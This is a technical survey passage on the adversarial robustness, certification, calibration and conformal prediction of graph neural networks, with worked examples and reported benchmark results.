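For a GCN on graphs with a class distance of 0.5, and a budget equal to each node's degree, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, reduced this share to 20.9% without hurting accuracy. These figures come from a deliberately weak attack that links each node to the most similar nodes of the other class. With Nettack, a much stronger attack, the GCN's share was still 11.4%.

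On Cora ML, half of the papers with a single link kept their original predictions after more than ten changes in a similarly weak test. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the predictions that withstood the most changes, but they have no reference classifier to confirm it. This result is consistent with the finding that one link can make a GCN misclassify a paper on Cora, because predictions differ greatly in how easily they change and the two tests were designed to find opposite kinds of weakness.

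Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on what the links represent. In the synthetic graphs, each node gets its label before its links, so adding fake links later doesn't change the label. The most likely label changes only because the reference classifier treats the fake links as genuine evidence, and a model is therefore right to keep its answer. The same is true of a forged citation, which doesn't change a paper's label.

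A prediction should change when the new links reflect a real change in the node. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over an honest user's account. The account's new connections are signs that it has become malicious, but an over-robust model would still classify it as honest. A tester needs to decide whether the links reflect a real change before counting an unchanged prediction as a success.

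### Could a real adversary make these changes?

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, defend the grey-box assumption for citation networks on the grounds that anyone can look up papers, their citations and their topics, while the model stays private. But an attacker who can look up this information cannot necessarily change it.

Most of the tests above allow removing links as well as adding them, and some allow links between any two nodes, but a real attacker may have less control. An author can influence the prediction for someone else's paper by citing it, because a GCN usually treats citations as two-way links and the cited paper gains a new neighbour. But the author can't delete a citation between two other papers. Similarly, an account holder can send payments but can't erase the bank's record of them.

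Realistic attacks with global budgets are even harder to imagine. Gosch and colleagues note that a budget of 5% of Cora's links allows 263 changes anywhere in the graph. An attacker would need access to the archive's database to change that many citations between other people's papers, and could then presumably edit the predicted subjects directly.

Creating new nodes is often more practical, since many services let people open several accounts. Foth and colleagues built a fairly realistic test of this kind for models that detect fake news from the pattern of retweets. They added existing users as new retweeters, but only in ways that produced a possible retweet tree. Changing 2% of the links could still halve a model's accuracy. The models classified whole graphs, so the figure doesn't apply to node classification, but it shows that realistic restrictions don't always prevent large drops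 in accuracy.

All this evidence comes from researchers altering benchmark graphs, so it shows what a capable adversary could achieve under stated rules but not how often anyone tries. White-box tests are still useful to a developer, because a model that withstands them is less likely to be vulnerable to an adversary who knows less about it. The developer of a fraud detector would learn more by restricting the tester to what a customer can do: open accounts, make payments and fill in a profile.

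### Graph transformers and language models

Newer designs rely less on averaging over neighbours, so they may have different weaknesses. In a graph transformer, every node can draw information directly from every other node. Foth and colleagues tested five such models with white-box evasion attacks. Their only node-classification data were synthetic graphs with six clusters and one labelled node per cluster. On these graphs, the transformers withstood attacks with small budgets better than message-passing networks did, but they also had higher accuracy before the attacks. Most of the damaging changes involved the labelled nodes, and even random changes did considerable harm, so the result may be due more to this unusual task than to the architecture.

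Language models can help graph models by turning each node's text into better features. Ma and colleagues combined eight such text encoders with GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE to make 24 models, and poisoned the links or the text of four datasets. The models lost less accuracy than a baseline with simple text features, especially when there were many changes. One dataset consisted of papers released after many of the language models, so the advantage is unlikely to have come from having seen the answers in training. The results on synthetic graphs may explain the advantage, since it takes more links to outweigh the features when the classes' features are further apart. But these were grey-box tests, so they leave open the same question as the benchmark does for GNNGuard.

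Some newer models can classify the nodes of a graph without being trained on it. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these models on six graphs. Some predict with a graph neural network. Others use a language model to predict from either a written description of the graph or tokens (numerical inputs computed from the graph). The table shows the average percentage of its original accuracy that a model lost.

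| Type of model | Altered links | Altered text | Added nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 18.4 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| Language model, graph as written description | 3.1 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| Language model, graph as tokens | 2.5 | 20.3 | 7.0 |

The graph neural networks were most vulnerable to changes in the graph around a node, and the language models to changes in the node's own text, which fits how each type of model works. Neither GNNGuard nor the Jaccard-GCN filter gave consistent protection in this setting, perhaps because a similarity rule that works on one graph can fail on another.

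At the highest setting for altered text, the testers had another language model rewrite the text of 40% of the test nodes, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B on Cora fell by 38.8%. Llama must therefore have misclassified nearly every rewritten paper that it had previously classified correctly, unless the rewriting also affected many of the other papers. The testers wanted fluent text of similar length that pointed away from the original class. Some of the rewritten texts may describe a different subject, in which case the new prediction was justified, the reference label was out of date, and the drop in accuracy overstates the model's errors.

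The small losses from altered links also depend on how the models were tested. Zhang and colleagues computed all the link changes on a GCN, so they did not look for the language models' own weak points. *TrustGLM* (2025) reports that, across several designs, language models that rely more on the graph are harmed more when its links change. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), an attack built for graphs with text cut a language-model classifier's accuracy on Cora by 76.3%.

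### Sensitivity without errors in circuit designs

A tester who can only query a model can still measure how much its outputs change when its inputs change slightly. *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists* (Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2026) does this for models that inspect chip designs, where the nodes are logic gates and the links are the wires between them. One task was to find the gates of a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in the design. The tests changed the gates' features, such as gate type and number of inputs, but not the wires.

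A two-layer GCN classified all 36,715 test gates correctly. Adding random noise to the features changed its outputs about four times as much for Trojan gates as for clean gates (0.097 against 0.023). Karn and colleagues interpret this as hidden fragility in an accurate model.

Their other measurements make that interpretation less certain. They treat any value below 0.1 on this measure as stable, so both groups count as stable. The smallest feature change needed to alter a Trojan prediction reached 20, the highest value recorded, and they treat anything above 0.5 as robust. The outputs for Trojan gates were more sensitive, but there is little evidence that small changes made them wrong.

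The clearer weakness was in the second task, identifying the type of each gate. The model was right on 92.3% of test gates, but even for the most robust gate type, an average change of 0.032 was enough to alter the prediction. That is well inside the range that Karn and colleagues call highly vulnerable. It is unclear what such a change would mean in a real chip, because a gate must have a whole number of inputs, and rewiring it would change the links as well as the features.

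## Proving that a prediction cannot be changed

A certificate gives a lower limit on a prediction's robustness and a successful attack gives an upper limit, but the two can be far apart. Suppose a certificate covers two changes to the links around a node, and the best known attack needs nine. The prediction then withstands at least two changes and at most eight, but neither result shows where in that range the true limit lies. Finding it requires an exact method, which always either finds a successful change or proves that there is none.

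### Wrong predictions can have certificates too

A certificate covers the label the model predicts, whether or not it matches the reference label. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) checked all 3,312 papers in their version of CiteSeer. For 3,160 of them, they proved that deleting any one link could not change the prediction to one particular other class. Their model misclassified 28% of its 1,656 test papers, or about 469. Only 152 papers in the whole graph lacked a certificate, so at least 317 of the wrong predictions must have had one.

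The certified ratio is the share of all predictions that have a certificate, while certified accuracy is the share that are both certified and correct. A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same under every change it covers, including any that should alter it, so it can't rule out over-robustness.

### Voting over random copies of the graph

Randomised smoothing turns any model into a voting classifier whose votes are hard to shift. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted it to graphs:

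1. Make many copies of the graph, deleting and adding links at random in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and take the majority vote as the prediction.
3. Use the votes to calculate a lower limit on the winning class's true share, at a chosen level of confidence.
4. Work out how many deliberate changes it would take to bring that share down to half.

Deletions and additions need separate probabilities because real graphs have only a small share of their possible links. In a graph of 2,810 papers, adding or deleting each possible link with a probability of 1% would give each paper about 28 random links, while the average paper has six real ones.

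To see how the guarantee works in the five-paper graph, suppose we make random copies by deleting each link with probability 0.8 and adding none. The ordinary model misclassifies paper D because of its link to A, but D gets a vote for operating systems in every copy without that link, so the correct class wins with 80% of the votes. If someone adds a link to the graph, 80% of the random copies will lack it, and those copies look exactly like copies of the original graph. Even if all the votes from copies with the added link were wrong, the correct class would keep $0.8 \times 80\% = 64\%$ of the votes.

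For deletions, the argument runs in the other direction. A random copy of the original graph already lacks any given link 80% of the time, so the 20% of votes against D's class can grow to at most $20\%/0.8 = 25\%$. If $p$ is the winner's share on the original graph, then

$$\text{share after } a \text{ additions} \ge 0.8^a\,p, \qquad \text{opposing share after } r \text{ deletions} \le \frac{1-p}{0.8^r}.$$

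| Paper | Majority vote | Share of votes | Additions certified | Deletions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | operating systems (right) | 80% | 2 | 4 |
| C | operating systems (wrong) | 67% | 1 | 1 |

The model needs paper C's link to A to classify C correctly, and most copies of the graph lack that link. C's share counts tied scores as votes for machine learning. The ordinary model was right about C and wrong about D, and the vote reverses both results. The certificate applies to the voting classifier, so a developer who deploys the original model doesn't get the guarantee.

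Deleting all five links would not change D's vote, because the only link that misleads the model is one of them. The certificate covers only four deletions because it is based on the vote shares alone and must hold even for the worst model that could produce them.

The shares can be calculated exactly for five links, but a real graph requires sampling. If 800 of 1,000 copies voted for D's class, the lower limit on that class's share would be about 77% at 99% confidence. Certifying two additions requires 78.1%, so only one could be certified. With 8,000 votes out of 10,000, the limit rises to about 79%, which is enough to certify both.

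Bojchevski and colleagues used a million samples and 99% confidence, and trained their models on randomly altered graphs to make the votes accurate. Certifying a GCN on every test node of Cora-ML, a graph of 2,995 papers, took less than 25 minutes, or about half a second per node. They also certified predictions on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes.

The method certified the GCN's predictions against an average of 10.0 removed features or 3.4 added ones. Using the same 10% probability for removals and additions reduced both averages to 2.0. Changes to links were harder to certify, and added links were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three architectures they tested was really robust.

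Certificates against deletions also protect against a few forged links already in the graph. Deleting those links from the observed graph gives the clean graph, which the certificate covers, so the prediction is the same as it would have been without the forgery.

### Searching all permitted changes

Constraint solving gives an exact answer for the original model. GNNev, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, describes an attack as a set of equations and inequalities and asks a general-purpose solver whether they have a solution:

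1. Give each link that may change a variable that is 1 if the link changes and 0 if it doesn't, and limit their sum to the budget. Give each feature that may change a permitted range.
2. Write out the network's calculations for the target node and everything close enough to affect it.
3. Require some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one.

Any solution is a successful attack, so proving that none exists proves the prediction robust. To save time, GNNev first gives the solver only the last layer and lets the outputs of earlier layers take any value within calculated limits. If even this looser problem has no solution, the prediction is robust and the search can stop. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer, which involves many more nodes, and tries again.

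The table shows results for a three-layer GraphSAGE that sums the representations of each node's neighbours. The solver could delete any links up to the budget but not add any, and it had five minutes for each node.

| Deletions allowed | Cora, % of nodes certified | Cora, seconds per node | CiteSeer, % of nodes certified | CiteSeer, seconds per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9 | 5.1 | 95.4 | 6.1 |
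| 2 | 88.8 | 5.1 | 93.0 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 6.9 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 83.1 | 8.1 | 90.3 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 83.1 | 7.8 | 90.0 | 9.4 |

These shares are too favourable because Liu and colleagues checked each predicted class against only one of Cora's six other classes, to allow a comparison with an older tool. In their other experiments, they checked against all the other classes. There, models that average the representations of a node's neighbours were often much less robust than models that sum them or take the maximum.

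Additions are a bigger problem for the method because a node in Cora could gain a link to any of 2,707 others, and the solver slows down sharply as the list of possible changes grows. Liu and colleagues therefore allowed only one randomly chosen new link into each node. The result is exact for the changes they allowed but does not cover the thousands of links they left out.

The method is more convincing for a narrow, realistic change. On a graph of 11,944 Amazon users, Liu and colleagues let the solver change only the length of a username, to anything from 1 to 10. They tested 1,000 correctly classified users, each with at most 200 nodes within three links. Changing the username length could alter the prediction for 29.1% of them, and the other 70.9% are provably safe from this change. The average user has at least 29 links, so the 200-node limit probably excludes most well-connected users.

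Faster tools exist for changes to links alone. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replace the general solver with a quick check that returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". After an "unknown", their tool picks one undecided link and repeats the check on the graph with and without it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this tool outperforms GNNev. But the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. With this tool, the number of cases to check can double with every undecided link.

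### Carrying a set of inputs through the layers

Reachability analysis starts from all the permitted inputs at once and calculates a region that must contain every possible output. If each feature in the five-paper graph can vary by up to 0.2 in either direction, paper B's score after one round must lie between 0.39 and 0.77, so its prediction can't change. D's score must lie between 0.04 and 0.45, so its wrong prediction can't change either. A's score ranges from −0.01 to 0.43, so some permitted inputs change its label.

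This calculation is exact because a single round without a non-linear function only multiplies and adds. ReLU bends the region into a shape that takes a lot of computation to describe, so most tools replace it with a simpler shape that contains it. The proof holds if this enlarged region stays on the correct side of the boundary. If the region crosses the boundary, the result can be inconclusive, because the crossing may be due to a real failure or only to the enlargement.

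Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present GNNV in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*. GNNV applies this method to changes in node and link features, while the links themselves stay fixed. The main tests used models that predict voltages in power grids, and a prediction counted as safe if it stayed within the grid's operating limits. The table shows the percentage of predictions proved safe when the power entering or leaving each node could vary slightly.

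| Nodes in the grid | Variation of 0.1%, % proved safe | Seconds per grid | Variation of 1%, % proved safe | Seconds per grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.2 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| 39 | 89.7 | 2.5 | 71.7 | 18.5 |
| 118 | 91.5 | 2.8 | 76.8 | 16.9 |

Also letting the properties of the power lines vary by 1% lowered these percentages by at most 0.2 points. A certified voltage is still a prediction, so the true voltage could be outside the limits.

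Tumlin and colleagues also tested models that classify whole graphs. On ENZYMES, a set of small protein graphs, GNNV certified 45 of 81 predictions when features could vary by 0.005, 9 at 0.01 and none at 0.02. The time per graph rose from 8 to 98 seconds. An existing tool named CORA (unrelated to the citation network) certified 37, 3 and none at the same settings, in about 0.2 seconds per graph. None of these tests used a standard node-classification graph, so they don't show how many papers in Cora or PubMed the method could certify.

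### Certificates against poisoned training data

A certificate against poisoning has to cover every model that the altered training data could produce. One solution is to limit how far a change can spread by splitting the training labels into groups by a fixed rule, training a separate model on each group, and letting the models vote. A changed label affects one group and therefore at most one vote. If 35 of 50 models vote for the winner and 10 for the runner-up, the prediction withstands any 12 label changes, since the worst outcome is 23 votes to 22.

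This works well for images, where a thousand groups can share 50,000 labels, but graphs have too few labels, as Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. When 40% of Cora-ML's papers are labelled and split into 281 groups, each model gets about four labels for seven classes. Even with 80 groups, the vote's accuracy falls from 79% to about 40%. Splitting the links is no better, because with more than 50 groups hardly any node has a neighbour left. The models then behave like MLPs, which don't use links and so can't be affected by changes to them.

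Gosch and colleagues let each model add labels and links to its own group, predicting them from the data in that group. A change still affects only one vote, and they report stronger guarantees on several benchmarks with little loss of accuracy. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also uses voting, but divides the graph into subgraphs so that the certificate can cover arbitrary changes to nodes, features and links.

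*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact certificate for changes to training labels. It uses the fact that an extremely wide network, trained in a certain way, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a simpler classifier. Equations can describe the result of training a support vector machine, so a solver can search over the labels and the resulting model together. The guarantee is exact for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for sufficiently wide ones.

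Most of the tests used small two-class problems. The one drawn from Cora-ML had 20 labels, so a budget of 5% meant one wrong label. The result depends on whether an adversary can change a different label for each test node or must change the same one for all of them. With a separate choice for each node, the certified accuracy after one wrong label was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for an MLP baseline. With four wrong labels, no graph network had any certified predictions left.

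A single choice of wrong labels for the whole test set is more realistic, since a developer normally trains the model once. In that setting, the GCN's certified ratio on random samples of 50 test nodes was 86.4% for one wrong label, 55.6% for two and 46.8% for three. It hardly fell further between three and six wrong labels, and Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why. The solver's computation can grow exponentially with the number of labels, which limited them to graphs about the size of Cora-ML and CiteSeer.

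### What no algorithm can verify

Each of these certificates covers one graph and a limited set of changes. A broader guarantee would cover every graph that a model could receive. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a guarantee holds for models that classify whole graphs.

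Their proof uses Post's correspondence problem. Given a set of tiles, each with one word on top and another below, the problem is to decide whether copies of the tiles can form a row in which the top and bottom spell the same text. No algorithm can do this for every set of tiles. Sälzer and Lange show how to build a network that outputs zero only for a graph that encodes such a row. An algorithm that could always tell whether some graph makes a network output zero would therefore solve Post's problem, so no such algorithm exists.

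The theorem assumes that the graphs can be of any size, with up to four links per node, and that the features can take unlimited values, such as any positive whole number. It also assumes that the networks sum over neighbours and use ReLU. It does not cover robustness within a fixed budget on a known graph, because the size of the graph is then limited.

For node classification, Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is possible if the number of links per node is limited. With three layers and at most four links per node, a tree of at most 53 nodes can represent everything the network uses for a prediction. Such a tree has finitely many possible shapes, and for each one the graph network becomes an ordinary neural network, which existing methods can verify. With 36 links per node and only two layers, the tree can have 1,297 nodes, which makes checking every shape impractical. Their result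 also fails if the guarantee can require one node to have links to all the others.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which weakens the assumption about unlimited values, but verification remains computationally hard. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) places the verification of limited-precision networks in a class of problems that most computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) extends the analysis to networks with a readout, a step that combines information from all the nodes in the graph.

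## Whether confidence reveals which predictions are wrong

A certificate can hold for a wrong prediction as well as a right one, so testers need other evidence of correctness. The easiest to obtain is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class. Three properties affect how useful confidence is, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

- Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy: of the predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% are right.
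- Ranking means that wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones.
- Stability means that the predictions stay the same when the developer trains the model again.

### Calibration and ranking in ten nodes

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ predictions:

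$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an uninformative one scores 0.5.

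Suppose a model with two classes makes ten predictions, of which eight are right.

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, % | 74 | 73 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 56 | 55 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| After rescaling, % | 95.8 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Prediction | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |

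With two bins, 50–75% and 75–100%, all the original confidences fall in the lower bin. Their mean is 63% and the accuracy is 80%, so the model is underconfident and its ECE is 17 points. There are 16 ways to pair a correctly classified node with a misclassified one. The correctly classified node has higher confidence in 12 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen on labelled validation nodes. The second row uses $T = 1/3$. The upper bin now has 94.4% confidence and 100% accuracy, the lower bin has 61.7% and 60%, and the ECE falls to 3.7 points. The AUROC is still 0.75. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two raw scores, the confidence is

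$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-|\delta|/T}},$$

which rises with $|\delta|$ for every positive $T$. Rescaling therefore can't change the order of the nodes. It can still be worth doing, for example if a company blocks accounts automatically above 95% confidence.

Good calibration doesn't imply a good ranking either. A model that gave all ten nodes a confidence of 80% would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

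With three or more classes, applying the same temperature to every node can change which nodes have the highest confidence. Suppose one node has class probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first node has higher confidence before scaling, but at $T = 1/3$ its confidence is 0.515 and the second node's is 0.687.

### The finding that graph neural networks are underconfident

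In *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that GCN and GAT were underconfident on four citation networks. They grouped predictions into 20 bins by confidence, and accuracy was higher than confidence in most of them. Image classifiers, by contrast, are typically overconfident.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, confirmed the tendency on most of seven graphs. Coauthor Physics was an exception, with almost no bias. Besides the general underconfidence, they identified four factors:

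- Confidence varied more between nodes than it did for an image classifier, so one correction might not suit every node.
- Training nodes and their direct neighbours tended to be better calibrated than nodes further away.
- Nodes that were less confident than their neighbours tended to be worse calibrated.
- Nodes whose predicted label matched most of their neighbours' predicted labels were much better calibrated.

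They used these factors to give each node its own temperature. On Cora, a single temperature reduced the GCN's ECE from 13.0 to 3.9 points, and separate temperatures reduced it only slightly further, to 3.6. Separate temperatures helped more on CoraFull, a larger citation network, where ECE was 6.5 points without temperature scaling, 5.5 with a single temperature and 3.8 with separate ones.

More recent results still show underconfidence on citation networks. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of it to weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Smaller weights in the last layer bring the raw scores closer together, which has the same effect as a temperature above 1. Reducing that penalty and moving each node's representation towards its predicted class lowered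 the GCN's ECE on Cora from 13.5 to 3.4 points. The explanation is incomplete, because weight decay would do the same in an image classifier. The second change raises confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones, so a lower ECE doesn't show that errors are easier to find.

An overall bias in a model's confidence can also hide the opposite bias in a group of nodes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, found that a GCN was underconfident on PubMed as a whole but overconfident in its high-confidence predictions for the best-connected quarter of papers. The existing calibration methods they tested raised confidence for these papers too, which made the overconfidence worse.

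### Heterophilic graphs

Local homophily affects how much confidence a prediction deserves. In the two-class example with features that average +1 or −1 and noise of standard deviation 1, suppose a node's average over itself and its $d$ neighbours is $x$. If its local homophily is $h$, the log-odds that it belongs to the +1 class are

$$2\,\big(1 + d(2h-1)\big)\,x.$$

For a node with four neighbours and an average of 0.2, the chance of the +1 class is 88% if $h = 1$, 77% if $h = 0.75$, 60% if $h = 0.5$ and 40% if $h = 0.25$. A model whose only input is the average has to give the same confidence in all four cases. If it was trained on nodes with $h = 0.75$, it will be underconfident when $h = 1$ and overconfident when $h = 0.5$ or $h = 0.25$.

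Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, prove a version of this for any number of classes and use it to set a temperature for each node. Computing true local homophily requires labels, so they estimate it with a small extra GCN. They tested GCN and GAT on 18 graphs, with ten runs for each. The table shows the ECE in percentage points, averaged over both networks. Tolokers is a graph of crowdsourcing workers.

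| Graph | Uncorrected | One temperature | HoTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| PubMed | 12.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Roman-empire | 12.3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Tolokers | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Texas | 21.9 | 21.6 | 15.4 |

ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, but the second column gives some evidence. A single temperature mostly raises or lowers confidence across all predictions, so it helps only if most of the errors are in the same direction. That seems to be true of Cora and Roman-empire, but not of Tolokers. Heterophily alone therefore doesn't determine whether a simple correction will work.

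HoTS had the lowest average ECE of the nine methods compared, at 4.79 points. The runner-up, which sets temperatures from entropy and ignores the links, averaged 5.37. About nine-tenths of that difference comes from the tiny graphs Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin. On graphs this small, with 70% of the nodes in the test set and 15 bins, a bin would contain at most about 12 nodes on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy would have an ECE of about 11 points by chance. The evidence that homophily improves calibration beyond what entropy does is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages.

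### Does better calibration find more errors?

Tae and colleagues also measured the models' accuracy after discarding the least confident predictions. This tests how well confidence ranks predictions on real graphs, most of which have more than two classes.

| Predictions kept | Uncorrected, % right | One temperature, % right | HoTS, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.4 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| 90% | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
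| 70% | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.8 |

HoTS cut the average ECE from 11.4 to 4.8 points but hardly changed which predictions ranked as least confident. With each graph weighted equally, the least confident 30% of predictions contained about 43% of the errors before correction and 44% after it. Both figures exceed the 30% that random selection would find, but most of the errors were still among the more confident predictions.

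Uncertainty may be less useful for identifying wrong predictions on heterophilic graphs. Bao and colleagues followed individual nodes through the four layers of a GCN and measured how closely uncertainty tracked the probability given to the true class. The average correlation was 0.63 on homophilic graphs and 0.13 on heterophilic ones.

### Calibration after a distribution shift

A temperature fitted on old data can be wrong for new data. Bahi analyses a simple two-class network that was calibrated on a graph with edge homophily $h_s$ and then applied to one with edge homophily $h_t$. If the model reports a confidence of $\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, its true accuracy is $\sigma(\kappa t)$, with

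$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,\big(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\big)}{(2h_s-1)\,\big(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\big)}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how clearly the features separate the classes. With $\rho = 1$ and $h_s = 0.8$, predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 65% of the time if homophily falls to 0.6, and 97% of the time if it rises to 0.9. Noisier features, by contrast, always push the model towards overconfidence.

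Bahi tested the effect of noisier features on five real graphs, using a simple classifier on features already averaged across linked nodes. On Roman-empire, mean confidence was 7 points below accuracy without added noise and 57 points above it at the strongest noise. On Minesweeper, the model was 7 points overconfident even without added noise. It is therefore not safe to assume that graph neural networks will be underconfident on a new graph or on shifted data.

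The table shows the ECE in percentage points at one fixed level of noise.

| Graph | Uncorrected | Temperature from old labels | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 14.5 | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| Amazon-ratings | 8.5 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Tolokers | 13.2 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Minesweeper | 12.3 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| Questions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

One temperature was enough on every graph, but choosing it well required labels from the shifted data. Bahi's method for choosing it without labels raised the ECE on Amazon-ratings from 8.5 to 43.2 points, because it relied on the accuracy estimate for that graph, which was far too high.

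### Sets of labels with a chosen coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, including a badly calibrated one. *Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the standard procedure:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled nodes that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score that is high when the model fits its true label badly, such as 1 minus the probability of that label.
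3. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.
4. For a new node, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine nodes have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the tester wants 80% coverage. The threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, so each set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A paper with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gets two labels, and a paper with 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 gets one.

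A less accurate model needs larger prediction sets to reach the same coverage. To reach 90% coverage, the GCN that classified 71.7% of the ogbn-arxiv test papers correctly would have to return two or more subjects for at least 18% of them. A model that guessed at random among 40 equally common subjects would need to return 36 subjects per paper.

The guarantee holds on average over possible choices of the nine, or the $n$, labelled nodes. With 100 labelled nodes and a large test set, coverage averages 90.1% across these choices, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points.

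### When the coverage guarantee holds

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that the scores of the set-aside nodes and the test nodes are equally likely in any order. Links between nodes seem to violate this assumption, and training on the test nodes' features seems to make the violation worse. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) concluded that the scores are not exchangeable in the transductive setting.

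*Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that conformal prediction can guarantee how often its sets of candidate labels include the true label, even when nodes depend on one another. The guarantee requires the model to treat the test nodes and the labelled nodes set aside for calibration alike. Transductive training does this because it uses the features and links of both groups and the labels of neither. If the tester chooses the set-aside nodes at random from the same pool as the test nodes, a different choice would leave every node's score unchanged. The guarantee would fail if the developer also used the set-aside labels to decide when to stop training.

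New nodes cause a different problem, because message passing changes the scores of the old nodes they link to. *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2024) corrects for this and restores the guarantee, provided that the nodes or links of the growing graph are exchangeable. The split by date in ogbn-arxiv doesn't meet that condition, since papers from 2019 are not a random sample of all the papers. For new nodes, the 2022 paper instead uses only labelled nodes near the test node and bounds how far coverage can fall short.

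Even when the guarantee holds, average coverage can hide low coverage in one group, just as average accuracy can hide low accuracy. If the prediction sets contain the true label for 846 of 900 older accounts and 54 of 100 new ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but coverage of the new accounts is only 54%. On the Questions dataset, a method that returned only "active" for every user would have 97% coverage with the smallest possible sets, but would miss every inactive user.

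A tester can run the procedure separately for each known group, but if a group has fewer than nine labelled nodes, 90% coverage requires every prediction set for that group to contain all the labels.

Even when 90% of all prediction sets contain the true label, sets with a single label can be wrong more than 10% of the time. If 600 of 1,000 nodes get a single label, and all 100 sets that miss the true label are among them, one in six of those single labels is wrong.

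### Predictions that change between training runs

Two models with the same accuracy can misclassify different nodes. In *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) trained a two-layer GCN and a GAT 50 times each on seven graphs, changing only the random starting weights. Two runs of the same model gave different labels to 1.6% to 10.5% of the test nodes, depending on the graph and the model.

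The GCN was least stable on Amazon Computers. Its accuracy was 81.0% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but two runs disagreed on 10.5% of the products. Another run gave a different label to a third of the products that one run misclassified, though some of those new labels were also wrong. Combining the figures for right and wrong predictions implies that another run correctly classified about 22% of one run's failure nodes. Across all the graphs and both models, the same calculation gives 5% to 22%.

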